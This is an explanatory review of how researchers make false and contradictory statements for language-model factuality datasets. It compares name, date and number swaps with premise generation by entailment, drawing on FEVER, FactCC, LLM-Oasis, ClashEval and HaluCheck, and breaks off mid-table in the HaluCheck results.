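# Making false and contradictory statements for language-model factuality: altering names, dates and numbers compared with generating premises by entailment

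## Claims, contradictions and entailment: the background

Language models write fluent text, some of which is false. Measuring this, or training a model to avoid it, requires a set of statements already known to be true or false. The set must include false statements because a model that always answers "true" would get full marks on a test made up only of true ones. Encyclopaedias supply plenty of true statements, but reliably false ones are scarce, so researchers often make their own. They can change a name, a date or a number in a true statement, or write a new statement that logically supports or contradicts it. Some of the resulting statements are not actually false, and working out which is a matter of elementary logic.

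### Why not collect real errors?

The alternative is to label the mistakes that models make in their own writing. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, considered this for HaluCheck, a benchmark (a standard test set) of about 42,000 pairs of correct and corrupted texts. They decided against it, describing hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported) as infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to annotate.

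Naturally occurring false claims can be scarce. OpenAI's chart for its GPT-5 models, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 4.5% of claims from gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, compared with 12.9% from the older GPT-4o. At the lower rate, a labeller who wanted 40,000 false claims would have to check nearly 900,000. Errors can be even rarer in expert text. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and found 20 hallucinations, about one for every 58 reviews.

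Captions with naturally occurring errors cost more to label, and the errors cluster in a few types. For *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a test of errors in long image captions, an annotation company charged 17 yuan for each caption that contained an error and 12 yuan for each that did not. Only 8 of the real errors concerned the scene and 1 the camera, too few to test either type. The version with inserted errors has 86 scene errors and 92 camera errors.

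Collected errors also become outdated, because they partly reflect the models that made them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a factuality test built from ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as wrong. These errors are natural, meaning that nobody planted them, but earlier models made them, and GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to repeat them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

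Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, that inserted errors reflect the procedure that produced them, so a good score on them may not carry over to the mistakes models make on their own. They also describe a compromise in which the builder withholds information that a model needs and records what it invents. The model produces these errors itself, but the conditions exaggerate some kinds of failure.

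### Claims and the relations between them

A claim is a declarative statement that can be true or false, though dataset builders usually add further requirements. In *Truth or Mirage?*, Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to extract 681,201 claims from Wikipedia passages, and required each claim to be atomic (containing no smaller claims) and self-contained (checkable without the surrounding text). The extracted claims did not always meet these requirements. Their worked example, on the Amazon rainforest, includes "The region includes territory belonging to nine nations", which nobody can check without knowing which region is meant.

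The negation of a claim says that the claim is not so, and exactly one of the two is true. Contradiction is a looser relation: two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true. Unless one is the exact negation of the other, both may be false. (Traditional logic calls such pairs contraries and keeps "contradictory" for exact negations. Research on language models uses "contradiction" for both.)

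Statement A entails statement B when B must be true if A is true, but B need not entail A. A premise is a statement from which a claim, or its denial, should follow, and a consequence is a statement that follows from the claim. "Mount Everest is more than 8,000 metres tall" is a consequence of "Mount Everest is 8,848 metres tall", but not a premise for it, because a mountain more than 8,000 metres tall need not be 8,848 metres tall.

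Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the first text is "Mount Everest is 8,848 metres tall", then "Mount Everest is more than 8,000 metres tall" is labelled entailment, "Mount Everest is 8,611 metres tall" is labelled contradiction, and "Climbers first reached the summit of Everest in 1953" is labelled neutral. The labels describe how the texts relate, not whether either is true, so one false sentence can entail another. Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020) observe in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* that NLI needs both texts at the start. A fact-checking system built on NLI therefore has to find trustworthy evidence first.

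Factuality is agreement with the real world, whereas faithfulness is agreement with a supplied document. If a guidebook gives Everest's height as 8,611 metres, a summary that repeats the figure is faithful but false. A summary that corrects it without saying so is true, but it is no longer faithful to the guidebook. Belikova and Rykov measure factuality against world knowledge at a given time, since some facts change.

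A label by construction marks a statement as true or false based on how it was made, without anyone checking it. Scirè and colleagues had GPT-4 falsify one claim from each of 81,275 passages, and they labelled the altered claims false because they had told the model to make them false. For example, GPT-4 changed "Brazil contains 60% of the rainforest" to a statement that most of the forest lies in Peru. The label is right, since 60% in Brazil leaves no majority for anywhere else. But GPT-4 changed the name of a place, which the prompt had forbidden, so an instruction to a model is weak evidence of what the model did. Scirè and colleagues also had people validate the quality of the data and used human annotation to build a separate test set of roughly 2,000 items.

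### Three examples

"Mount Everest is 8,848 metres tall" is a concrete claim because it names one thing and gives it one number. A perturbation makes a claim false by changing a detail. The natural detail to change here is the number, as in "Mount Everest is 8,611 metres tall", which uses the height of K2. Replacing Everest's name with K2's would be an entity swap, a perturbation that exchanges one named thing for another of the same type. A contradictory premise need not mention Everest at all, as in "No mountain on Earth is taller than 8,700 metres." To see that this contradicts the claim, a reader has to know that Everest is a mountain on Earth, and many generated premises depend on background knowledge of this sort.

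The claim "Eating a balanced diet improves overall health" is abstract and has no name, date or number to alter. Someone could change "improves" to "harms", but that reverses the whole claim. A contradictory premise is easy to write: "What people eat has no effect on their health." However, the claim describes a general tendency, so "Some people with balanced diets fall ill" is neutral, even though it sounds like an objection.

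Perturbation and premise generation can both produce a contradiction of "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level". Perturbation changes the number, giving "Water boils at 90 °C at sea level". The claim also states a physical regularity, which a generated premise can contradict, such as "At the air pressure found at sea level, water stays liquid up to 120 °C." As a rough rule, perturbation suits concrete claims and generated premises suit abstract ones, but this claim has both qualities.

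### When a false label follows from the logic

If a claim is true, any statement that contradicts it is false, because the two cannot both be true. The contradicting statement can therefore be labelled false without looking anything up. This inference justifies the false label in both methods, whether the contradicting statement came from a changed number or from a generated premise.

The inference does not work in reverse. If the claim is false, a statement that contradicts it may be true or false. "Mount Everest is 8,611 metres tall" and "Mount Everest is 8,000 metres tall" contradict each other, and both are false. Altering a false claim therefore does not necessarily make it true, so a builder who perturbs a mix of true and false claims cannot flip every label. Flipping every label is correct only if each claim is replaced by its exact negation. Two claims C and D contradict each other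 if they cannot both be true, whereas D is the negation of C if D is true exactly when C is false.

Entailment is also asymmetric. If a statement is true, everything it entails is true, and if a consequence is false, any statement that entails it is false. But a false statement can entail a true one, so a premise that supports a true claim may itself be false, and a false claim may have true consequences. For example, "Every mountain in the Himalayas is 8,848 metres tall" is obviously false, but it entails the true claim about Everest's height. The false claim that Everest is 8,611 metres tall entails the true claim that it is more than 8,000 metres tall.

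| New statement | If the original claim is true | If the original claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact negation of the claim | False | True |
| Contradicts the claim without being its exact negation | False | Either |
| Consequence of the claim | True | Either |
| Premise that entails the claim | Either | False |

All of this assumes strict definitions of contradiction and entailment. People and NLI models often apply a looser standard, something like "this gives me good reason to doubt that", so labels based on their judgement may be wrong by the strict definitions.

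### Both methods in one early dataset

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) published *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia. Each annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular page, along with the opening sentences of the pages it linked to, and wrote claims that each contained a single piece of information. The annotator then wrote six types of altered claims, called mutations in the paper. The guidelines illustrate these types with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK".

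| Mutation | Example from the guidelines, lightly edited | Relation to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | Same meaning |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before | Contradicts it |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France | Compatible with it |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | Compatible with it |
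| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London | Supposed to entail it |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU | Follows from it |

The change from the UK to France is essentially an entity swap. The guidelines define "more specific" and "more general" by implication. The more specific version should imply the original, so it is a premise, and the original should imply the more general version, so that is a consequence. Even the negation is closer to a contradictory premise than to a strict negation. If Obama had once changed planes in London but never toured the country, both sentences would be false. Annotators found negations hard to write. In trials, most struggled to do more than add "not" to the sentence, so the researchers redesigned the interface to highlight that word and discourage its use.

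Only one of these six examples conflicts with the original claim. Obama visited both Britain and France, which is possible because visiting a country, unlike being born in a given year, is not a single-valued relation (one with exactly one correct answer). A rule that marked every substitution as false would mislabel this example from the guidelines.

Thorne and colleagues had annotators label the claims in a separate stage instead of using such a rule. The annotators, who knew the page but not the source sentence, searched Wikipedia for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted claims and 35,639 without enough information. These counts include unaltered claims, so they do not show how often the mutations failed. On a sample of claims each labelled by five people, agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss'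 kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers also checked 227 examples themselves and found 4 with the wrong label, though more had insufficient evidence attached.

FEVER's labels deliberately avoid the words "true" and "false", since Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting. FEVER tests whether a claim agrees with Wikipedia, which usually but not always means that it agrees with the facts. In the guidelines, the researchers warned claim writers that some source text might be inaccurate and told them not to fact-check it. They later found that one Wikipedia page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st and another ranked it 42nd. If a dataset builder had changed 41 to 42 in a statement from the first page and labelled the result false, the second page would have supported the supposedly false statement.

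## How names, dates and numbers are altered, step by step

A dataset builder can alter names, dates and numbers almost entirely by machine. The builder needs a true sentence, a program that finds these details in it, and a supply of replacements. Builders differ mainly in where they get the replacements and how much of the rewriting they leave to a language model.

### One sentence through the pipeline

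Suppose the builder starts from an encyclopaedia article about Mount Everest.

1. Pick a true sentence: "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Everest on 29 May 1953."
2. Tag its entities. A named-entity recogniser, which is a program that finds names, dates and numbers and gives each a type, marks Hillary and Tenzing as people, Everest as a location and 29 May 1953 as a date.
3. Choose a slot, meaning the entity to replace. Here it is the date.
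4. Draw a replacement of the same type. The article also mentions 8 May 1978, when Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler became the first to climb Everest without bottled oxygen.
5. Rewrite the sentence: "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Everest on 8 May 1978."
6. Filter out bad results. If the program had drawn "May 29, 1953", the sentence would mean the same as before. If it had put Hillary in Tenzing's place, the sentence would read "Edmund Hillary and Edmund Hillary".
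7. Label the new sentence false, and store it with the original sentence and a record of the change.

The label at step 7 is right only if the new sentence contradicts the original, which depends on the slot and on the rest of the sentence. Replacing Hillary with Messner in "Edmund Hillary climbed Everest" produces another true statement, because Messner has also climbed Everest.

Type labels can be too broad at step 4. Everest and Kathmandu are both locations, but "reached the summit of Kathmandu" is nonsense. A recogniser with finer types would avoid some of these sentences but would leave fewer candidates for each slot.

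### FactCC: a million altered news sentences

FactCC is a model that checks whether a sentence in a summary agrees with the source news article, so it tests faithfulness rather than factuality. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* and made its training data with a pipeline much like the one above.

Kryściński and colleagues first studied the mistakes of existing summarisation models. Most involved a wrong name, number or pronoun, while errors in negation or common sense were less frequent. They then wrote rules to imitate these mistakes, because having people label a large training set would have been too expensive.

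In its first pass, the algorithm splits each article into sentences, picks one at random, applies every meaning-preserving transformation to it, and stores the original and its paraphrases as "consistent". In its second pass, it applies every meaning-changing transformation to each stored sentence and stores the results as "inconsistent". Some altered sentences therefore start from a paraphrase instead of the journalist's own words. Without these, a model could learn that thorough rewording is a sign of a consistent sentence.

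| Transformation | Example | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | "some 200 badges his department has handed out" → "about 200 badges issued by his department" | Consistent |
| Name swap | "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" → "Charlton coach Bordeaux" | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | "the $12.6million lien" → "the $3.45million lien" | Inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | "his estranged wife" → "your estranged wife" | Inconsistent |
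| Negation | "Snow was predicted" → "Snow wasn't predicted" | Inconsistent |
| Noise | "Snow was predicted" → "Snow was was predicted" | Unchanged |

The paraphrases come from back-translation, in which Google's translation service translated sentences into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and then back into English. For the swaps, the recogniser tags both the sentence and the article, and the program picks a random replacement from the article. The replacement must come from the same group as the original, either names or numbers. The name group includes people, places and institutions, so a football coach can be replaced with Bordeaux. The number group includes dates and every other kind of number, so the rules would allow a year to replace a sum of money.

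The program swaps a pronoun only for another of the same grammatical class, such as one possessive for another. To negate a sentence, it adds "not" after an auxiliary verb such as "was", or removes "not" if the sentence is already negative. It also adds noise to the training examples, whatever their label, by repeating or deleting random words. Summarisation models make these mistakes too, and repeating a word does not make a sentence factually wrong.

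The source articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail. The final training set has 1,003,355 examples, of which 50.2% are inconsistent. Applying four meaning-changing transformations to every stored sentence would normally produce far more inconsistent examples than consistent ones, so the researchers presumably sampled from the output to balance the two.

They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to label a sentence as consistent or inconsistent with a whole article. Because the pipeline records the position of each change, they could also train a version that highlights suspicious words. In a separate experiment, people took an average of 178 seconds per example with these highlights, compared with 225 seconds without them. Their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25 on Fleiss' kappa, which is still low.

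### Swaps compared with entailment data

Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on natural errors, using sentences written by ten summarisation systems. They labelled 503 sentences by hand for the test set and another 931 for development. They had tried crowdworkers first, but the workers disagreed too often for the labels to be reliable.

For comparison, they trained the same BERT model on two existing datasets: MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and FEVER, a set of human-written claims about Wikipedia. They removed the neutral examples from both. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent sentences, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

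| Training data | Balanced accuracy on the 503 sentences |
| --- | --- |
| MNLI | 51.51% |
| FEVER | 52.07% |
| FactCC's altered sentences | 74.15% |

This result shows that easily generated, rule-based errors can teach a model to catch some errors that nobody planted. It also looks like a decisive win for altered sentences over entailment data. About 85% of FactCC's hand-labelled sentences are consistent, so the test set has only about 75 inconsistent ones, but a 22-point gap is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

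However, the three training sets differ in more than how they were made. FactCC's examples pair a sentence with a whole article from the same news collection as the test articles, whereas MNLI pairs short texts on other subjects. Kryściński and colleagues suggest that the difference in subject matter could explain the result. They add that summarisation models probably make kinds of mistakes that the other datasets lack.

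Another experiment in the same paper suggests that input length also matters. Each model scored one correct and one incorrect claim against a single article sentence, and the correct claim was supposed to score higher. FactCC ranked the two claims wrongly 30.0% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a BERT model trained on entailment data and 32.4% for the best of the other entailment models. FactCC still did best, but its lead was a few points instead of 22.

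Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) give an example in *SummaC* where an entailment model, given a whole document and a three-sentence summary, assigned a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary, even though the last sentence had no support. They then split both texts into sentences, ran the model on every pair, and kept the highest entailment score for each summary sentence. These scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the low third score identifies the unsupported sentence. The summary's overall score is their average, 0.67.

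A refined version of this method reached 89.5% on FactCC's own test set, compared with FactCC's 74.15%. The 51.51% for MNLI is therefore weak evidence about the value of entailment data, because it mostly reflects using a sentence-level model on article-length input.

The 89.5% doesn't come from entailment data alone either. The refined version compares sentences using what it learned from entailment data, but instead of keeping only the highest score for a summary sentence, it sorts all the scores into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin. Laban and colleagues learned those weights from swap data, using 10,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples.

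Most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved common-sense errors in the summaries. People spot these easily, but Kryściński and colleagues found them hard to turn into rules. FactCC also judges one summary sentence at a time, so it misses errors that depend on two sentences, such as events in an impossible order.

### Replacements from inside or outside the document

FactCC takes every replacement from the article itself, but a replacement name can also come from elsewhere. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) built test data of both kinds to check automatic measures of how faithful a summary is. They call an error intrinsic if the wrong entity appears in the source document and extrinsic if it does not.

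Their pipeline first tags the entities in a summary. For an intrinsic error, it lists all the entities in the source document by type and replaces one in the summary with another of the same type. For an extrinsic error, it does the same with a list compiled from every document in the collection. As they describe it, that list includes the source document, so an occasional "extrinsic" swap may be intrinsic.

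One example is a summary about a meeting between the Irish Taoiseach (prime minister), Leo Varadkar, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. The intrinsic version swaps their nationalities, making Varadkar the Canadian Taoiseach and Trudeau the Irish prime minister. The extrinsic version calls Varadkar the "French Taoiseach". If the article never mentions France, a program can catch the extrinsic error by checking which words appear in the article. That check misses the intrinsic error because both nationalities appear there, so the program has to work out which nationality belongs to which man.

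This distinction requires a source document, so it applies to faithfulness tests. In a factuality test, the model sees only the claim, so "intrinsic" means only that the replacement comes from a text on the same subject. Such replacements tend to be more believable. For example, an article about a football match names many footballers, so one footballer's name is likely to be replaced with another's.

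Any swap needs a name, number or other item to replace, and an intrinsic swap also needs a suitable second entity in the document. Many summaries seem to lack one or the other. When Gabriel and colleagues tried to insert one entity-related error (a category that seems to include wrong pronouns), the pipeline altered about 59% of both one-sentence BBC summaries and dialogue summaries, and 75% of longer news summaries. When they tried to insert up to three, it altered between 86% and 94%, but summaries averaged only 1.6 to 2.2 errors. Keeping only the sentences that the pipeline altered will tilt a dataset towards text rich in names and numbers.

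### Same type, same fame, same person

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested whether a question-answering model relies on the passage it is given or on its memory. They replaced the answer everywhere it occurred in the passage, then asked the original question. They compared four policies for choosing the replacement.

Their program keeps only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. It links each answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, which supplies alternative names and lets the program look up the entity's popularity. The table shows how each policy changes a passage that describes the gates of heaven as "guarded by Saint Peter", and how people rated samples of 80 to 100 passages per policy. "Fluent" means the new answer fits the passage grammatically, and "correct"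 means a reader answering the question picked out the new answer.

| Policy | Where the replacement comes from | "Guarded by ..." | Fluent | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Alias | Other names for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Corpus | Answers of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | Wikidata entities of the same type, within a chosen range of page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
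| Type swap | Answers of a different type in the dataset | the United Nations | 16% | Not rated |

For Longpre and colleagues, the new name is the right answer because the passage supports it. Someone building a factuality dataset would instead label the altered sentences false. The alias policy is an exception. Simon Peter and Saint Peter are the same person, so a sentence that swaps one name for the other keeps its original label and can serve as a control, as FactCC's paraphrases do. A model that marks alias sentences as false is reacting to unfamiliar names rather than to errors.

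Popularity substitution got better ratings than corpus substitution, but this may have little to do with popularity. The popularity experiments used only people, who are easy to interchange, while corpus substitution covered all five types. With only five types, a substitute can match the original's type and still not fit the passage. Some of the resulting passages contain phrases such as "1000 sq metres farmers" or "His Airness River", and one defines "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile".

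The policies also had different effects on the model, a version of Google's T5. After corpus substitution, T5 rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on questions from Google searches, and up to 75% when trained on questions from news stories. When a word or name replaced a date or number, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. This is arguably the right response, since a passage that gives an organisation where a year should be is probably corrupt.

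Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, applied the idea to 13 language models that judge answers by comparing them with a reference answer, but swapped the reference. In one example, the original reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. They replaced him with either Joyce John II, a non-footballer drawn at random from the people in the dataset, or Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, whom GPT-5 suggested as a plausible wrong answer. The judge should then accept whichever name the new reference contains.

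On questions from Google searches, swapping in a random name cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 97.6% to 64.2%, while a plausible name cut it from 96.3% to 92.8%. GPT-5, the newest judge, lost less than 3 points either way. Tests with random names may therefore overstate how much accuracy models lose with plausible ones, at least for weaker models.

Fame had opposite effects in the two studies. T5 was more likely to answer with a replacement name if it was popular, at least on familiar questions, but the judges made more errors when the new reference was a famous person. This may be because T5 had to produce the name, which is easier when the name is common in its training data, while a judge trained on many facts about Elizabeth II has more grounds to reject her as a goalkeeper.

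Lee and colleagues also filtered more strictly than the older pipelines. They kept a random or plausible swap only if it conflicted with the judges' own beliefs. People also reviewed every entity tag, swap and generated answer.

### Leaving the rewriting to a language model

In that study, GPT-5 chose some of the replacements. A language model can also do the rewriting. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote two misleading versions of the evidence for each fact-checked claim. One version replaces key entities, and the other contradicts the evidence more broadly, which no swap rule can do.

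Using GPT-4o gives less control than a rule that replaces one name and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. Sun and colleagues warn that the model may introduce consistent stylistic patterns, unnatural wording or unrequested factual changes. They filtered the output automatically and had people check it, which reduces these problems but may not remove the stylistic patterns.

For LLM-Oasis, the dataset with the claim about Brazil and Peru, Scirè and colleagues gave GPT-4 nearly the whole job. They took the roughly 80,000 most visited English Wikipedia pages of 2023 and drew one five-sentence passage at random from each. A single prompt then asked GPT-4 to do four things:

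1. List the claims in the passage.
2. Subtly alter the most relevant claim so that it contains a critical error.
3. Write a true text that paraphrases the passage, based on the list of claims.
4. Write a false text that is as close as possible to the true one but includes the altered claim.

The paraphrase matters because the original Wikipedia passage was probably in the tested models' training data. Keeping the two texts close should make the error the only difference between them.

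Scirè and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to change names, dates or numbers and not to simply negate a verb, because they wanted errors that were hard to detect. LLM-Oasis was therefore meant to contain the errors that a swap pipeline cannot make. In a passage about skin protection, GPT-4 changed "Plants are biological agents that affect skin" to "Plants are chemical agents that affect skin". An entity recogniser would find nothing to replace in the original. It is debatable whether the new claim is plainly false, since poison ivy harms skin with an oil. GPT-4 did not always follow these instructions, however. Sample pairs in the guidelines for annotators include a swap of Billy Bob Thornton for Brad Pitt and a change from "was" to "was not".

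The skin example also shows that the paired texts can differ in more than the error. The true text mentions "flora and fauna" among the living things that affect skin. The false text that Scirè and colleagues print beside it includes the altered claim about plants but omits animals.

Generating the data cost about $2,000, or roughly 2.5 cents per pair of texts. Five linguists then checked 1,750 examples of each step. They judged correct 96.8% of the extracted claims, 98.6% of the altered claims, 90.4% of the true texts and 89.2% of the false texts. Many of the faults in the texts were omissions, which do not affect whether a text is true. Faults in the altered claims matter more because they can leave a "false" claim with the same meaning as the true one. One alteration changed "authored" to "wrote", and another changed "milder winter weather" to "warmer winter weather". If the checked sample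 is typical, about 1,200 of the 81,275 altered claims have this sort of problem. Scirè and colleagues recommend the unchecked data only for developing systems. For their test set, they kept only examples in which no annotator had found a fault at any step.

The test set supports two tasks. In the harder one, a model reads a whole text and decides whether it contains any error, either from memory or with 30 passages retrieved from Wikipedia. In the easier one, it judges a single claim using a true text that shows whether the claim is correct. The table gives balanced accuracy for models that saw no worked examples and answered without first writing an explanation.

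| Model | Whole text, from memory | Whole text, with search | Single claim, with evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 60.8% | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.2% | 58.8% | 91.8% |
| Phi-4 | 57.2% | 57.6% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8% | 54.7% | 84.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 51.2% | 50.5% | 72.9% |
| Small models trained on LLM-Oasis | Not tested | 69.2% | 93.3% |

All the general-purpose models in the table date from 2024, so their low scores on whole texts don't show how well current models would do. The gap between the tasks is more informative. Llama-3.3-70B could usually tell that a claim contradicted the evidence when given both, but did little better than chance at finding one false claim in a paragraph. The search found the relevant passage about 95% of the time, so missing evidence does not explain the gap. With search, nearly all the models labelled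 too many texts as true.

The small models have the highest scores in the table on both tasks, but their lead over GPT-4o on whole texts was not statistically significant. On single claims, Llama-3.3-70B (94.0%) and GPT-4o (93.9%) scored higher than the small models when prompted to explain before answering. The small models also had an advantage over FactCC because GPT-4 wrote the errors in both the training data and the test set of LLM-Oasis, while FactCC was trained on planted errors and tested on natural ones.

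## How large a change to make, and how it affects difficulty

The size of a change determines what a reader has to know to reject the altered statement. "Mount Everest is 88,480 metres tall" gives ten times the true height. Anyone who knows that airliners clear the highest mountains at about 11,000 metres can reject it without knowing Everest's height. "Mount Everest is 8,611 metres tall" is less than 3% off, so only someone who knows the height fairly precisely can reject it. Near misses therefore test knowledge of particular facts better than tenfold errors, which mostly test a general sense of scale.

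A small change to a date or number can be less plausible than a large one. Moving the first ascent of Everest ten years, from 29 May 1953 to 29 May 1963, gives a believable date. Moving it only three months, to 29 February 1953, gives a date that never existed, because 1953 was not a leap year.

The surrounding text can also reveal an error. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) distinguishes between errors that a reader can detect from context alone and errors that require outside knowledge. Language models did best on errors that conflicted with the surrounding text, but most errors in the test data required outside knowledge.

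### ClashEval: changing the same fact by different amounts

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran an early controlled experiment on the size of a change. GPT-4o wrote 1,294 questions from web pages and articles that contained the answers. The researchers altered the answer in each source text by set amounts and gave models the question with the altered text.

| Type of answer | Changes | Example |
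| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug doses, figures in the news, Olympic records | Multiplied by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10 | 30 mg → 3 mg, 45 mg or 300 mg |
| Years | Moved by up to 100 years either way | 1976 → 1965 or 1899 |
| Names | Slight, significant or comical | Bob Green → Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface |
| Places | Slight, significant or comical | Miami → Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme |

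The further the altered value was from a model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, while the source text gave 30 mg. It answered 30 mg when shown the original text and 45 mg when shown an altered one, but still answered 20 mg when the text gave 3 mg, 12 mg or 300 mg.

Claude Opus adopted the text's wrong answer in 31% of cases where its own answer was correct, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 63% for GPT-3.5. Models also adopted the text's answer more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

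ClashEval measures whether a model follows a wrong document, not whether it detects a false claim. A model that repeats its own answer may not have detected an error in the document. The standard prompt also included an instruction to use the supplied text, so models adopted wrong values partly because they were following instructions. In a separate test, models followed the text less often when prompted to use their own judgement than when prompted to adhere strictly to the text.

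The scales have problems too. For places, the slight change gives a real city and the significant change gives an invented one, so a model might reject Marisole because no such city exists. The effect of a multiplier also depends on the starting value. One of Wu and colleagues' published examples gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h. The real record is about twelve and a half minutes, so multiplying the "correct" value by ten brings it closer to the truth.

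### Plausible errors and newer models

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reran ClashEval's data on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The model answered 80% of the questions that came with an altered text, and 84% of those answers were wrong. The older test can therefore still mislead a small model, but these figures pool changes of every size, so they don't show how the size of a change affects difficulty.

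Most evidence from stronger models concerns plausibility rather than numerical distance. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) established what each model believed, then gave it a passage that agreed or conflicted with that belief. If a model believed that a boulder had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible conflicting passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer a multiple-choice question from its own knowledge. It chose its original answer 89.2% of the time after an agreeing passage, 71.8% after an implausible conflicting one and 33.7% after a plausible conflicting one.

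Some of the plausible passages may have been true, because they came from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones, so the two sets may also differ in style. Absurdity makes a factuality test easier but can make a faithfulness test harder. When told to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one.

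Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, tell the user about an error in a document. They used 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, each of which every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model expanded a wrong answer to each question into a document, such as a social-media post or a scientific article. The tested models then had to use that document in a task, such as drafting a leaflet. The tested models flagged the least plausible errors nearly every time, but the most plausible ones only about 25% of the time.

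This is the closest recent parallel to ClashEval's result, but the plausibility ratings came from the five models themselves. A model that can detect that a document is wrong will probably rate it as implausible, so the ratings and the flags may partly measure the same thing.

Models don't always catch absurd values, either. *NumPert* (2025) altered the numbers in fact-checking claims and tested models including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5. When the new number was negative, most models' accuracy was around 30–50%, and many treated the minus sign as a typo. Accuracy rose substantially when the prompt included one worked example of each type of change. A builder who includes impossible values should therefore tell models whether an apparent typo counts as a false claim.

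### HaluCheck: obvious, moderate and subtle errors

HaluCheck, the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, tests models directly on detecting, locating and correcting errors in a text. Qiu and colleagues count 42,980 pairs in English and Chinese. Of these, 26,946 come from Wikipedia passages and question-answering datasets, and 15,034 come from records of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The other 1,000 are descriptions of things that do not exist.

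The altered items fall into three tiers.

| Tier | Intended changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | Unrelated names, large numerical errors | An Israeli music duo formed in 2010 becomes a Norwegian duo formed in 1985 |
| Moderate | Similar names, medium-sized numerical errors | An Indian actress known for Hindi television becomes a Bangladeshi actress known for Marathi television |
| Subtle | Closely related names, small numerical errors, invented details | A song's run of 29 weeks becomes 28, and the text cites a magazine article that does not support it |

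Three language models wrote the errors, and an item stayed in the dataset only if all three gave it a high score. People then checked 100 items from each part of the dataset. They judged all the sampled texts valid, and about 98% of the individual changes in them. Agent records were harder to alter convincingly, with 92% of the individual changes valid in English and 84% in Chinese.

Models can answer "uncertain" when asked whether a text contains an error. A correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "uncertain" earns 0.5. Qiu and colleagues reason that admitting doubt is better than guessing wrongly but less useful than being right. The half point makes accuracy harder to interpret, because a model that always answers "uncertain" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random.

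The table gives results for seven of the 14 models on English texts, excluding the invented things. The third column shows accuracy on the texts that received a firm verdict. It is calculated by subtracting half the "uncertain" rate from accuracy, to remove the half credits, and dividing by the share of texts that received a firm verdict.

| Model | Accuracy | "Uncertain" | Correct when firm | Locating errors | Correcting located errors |
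| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 91.8% | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 81.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% |
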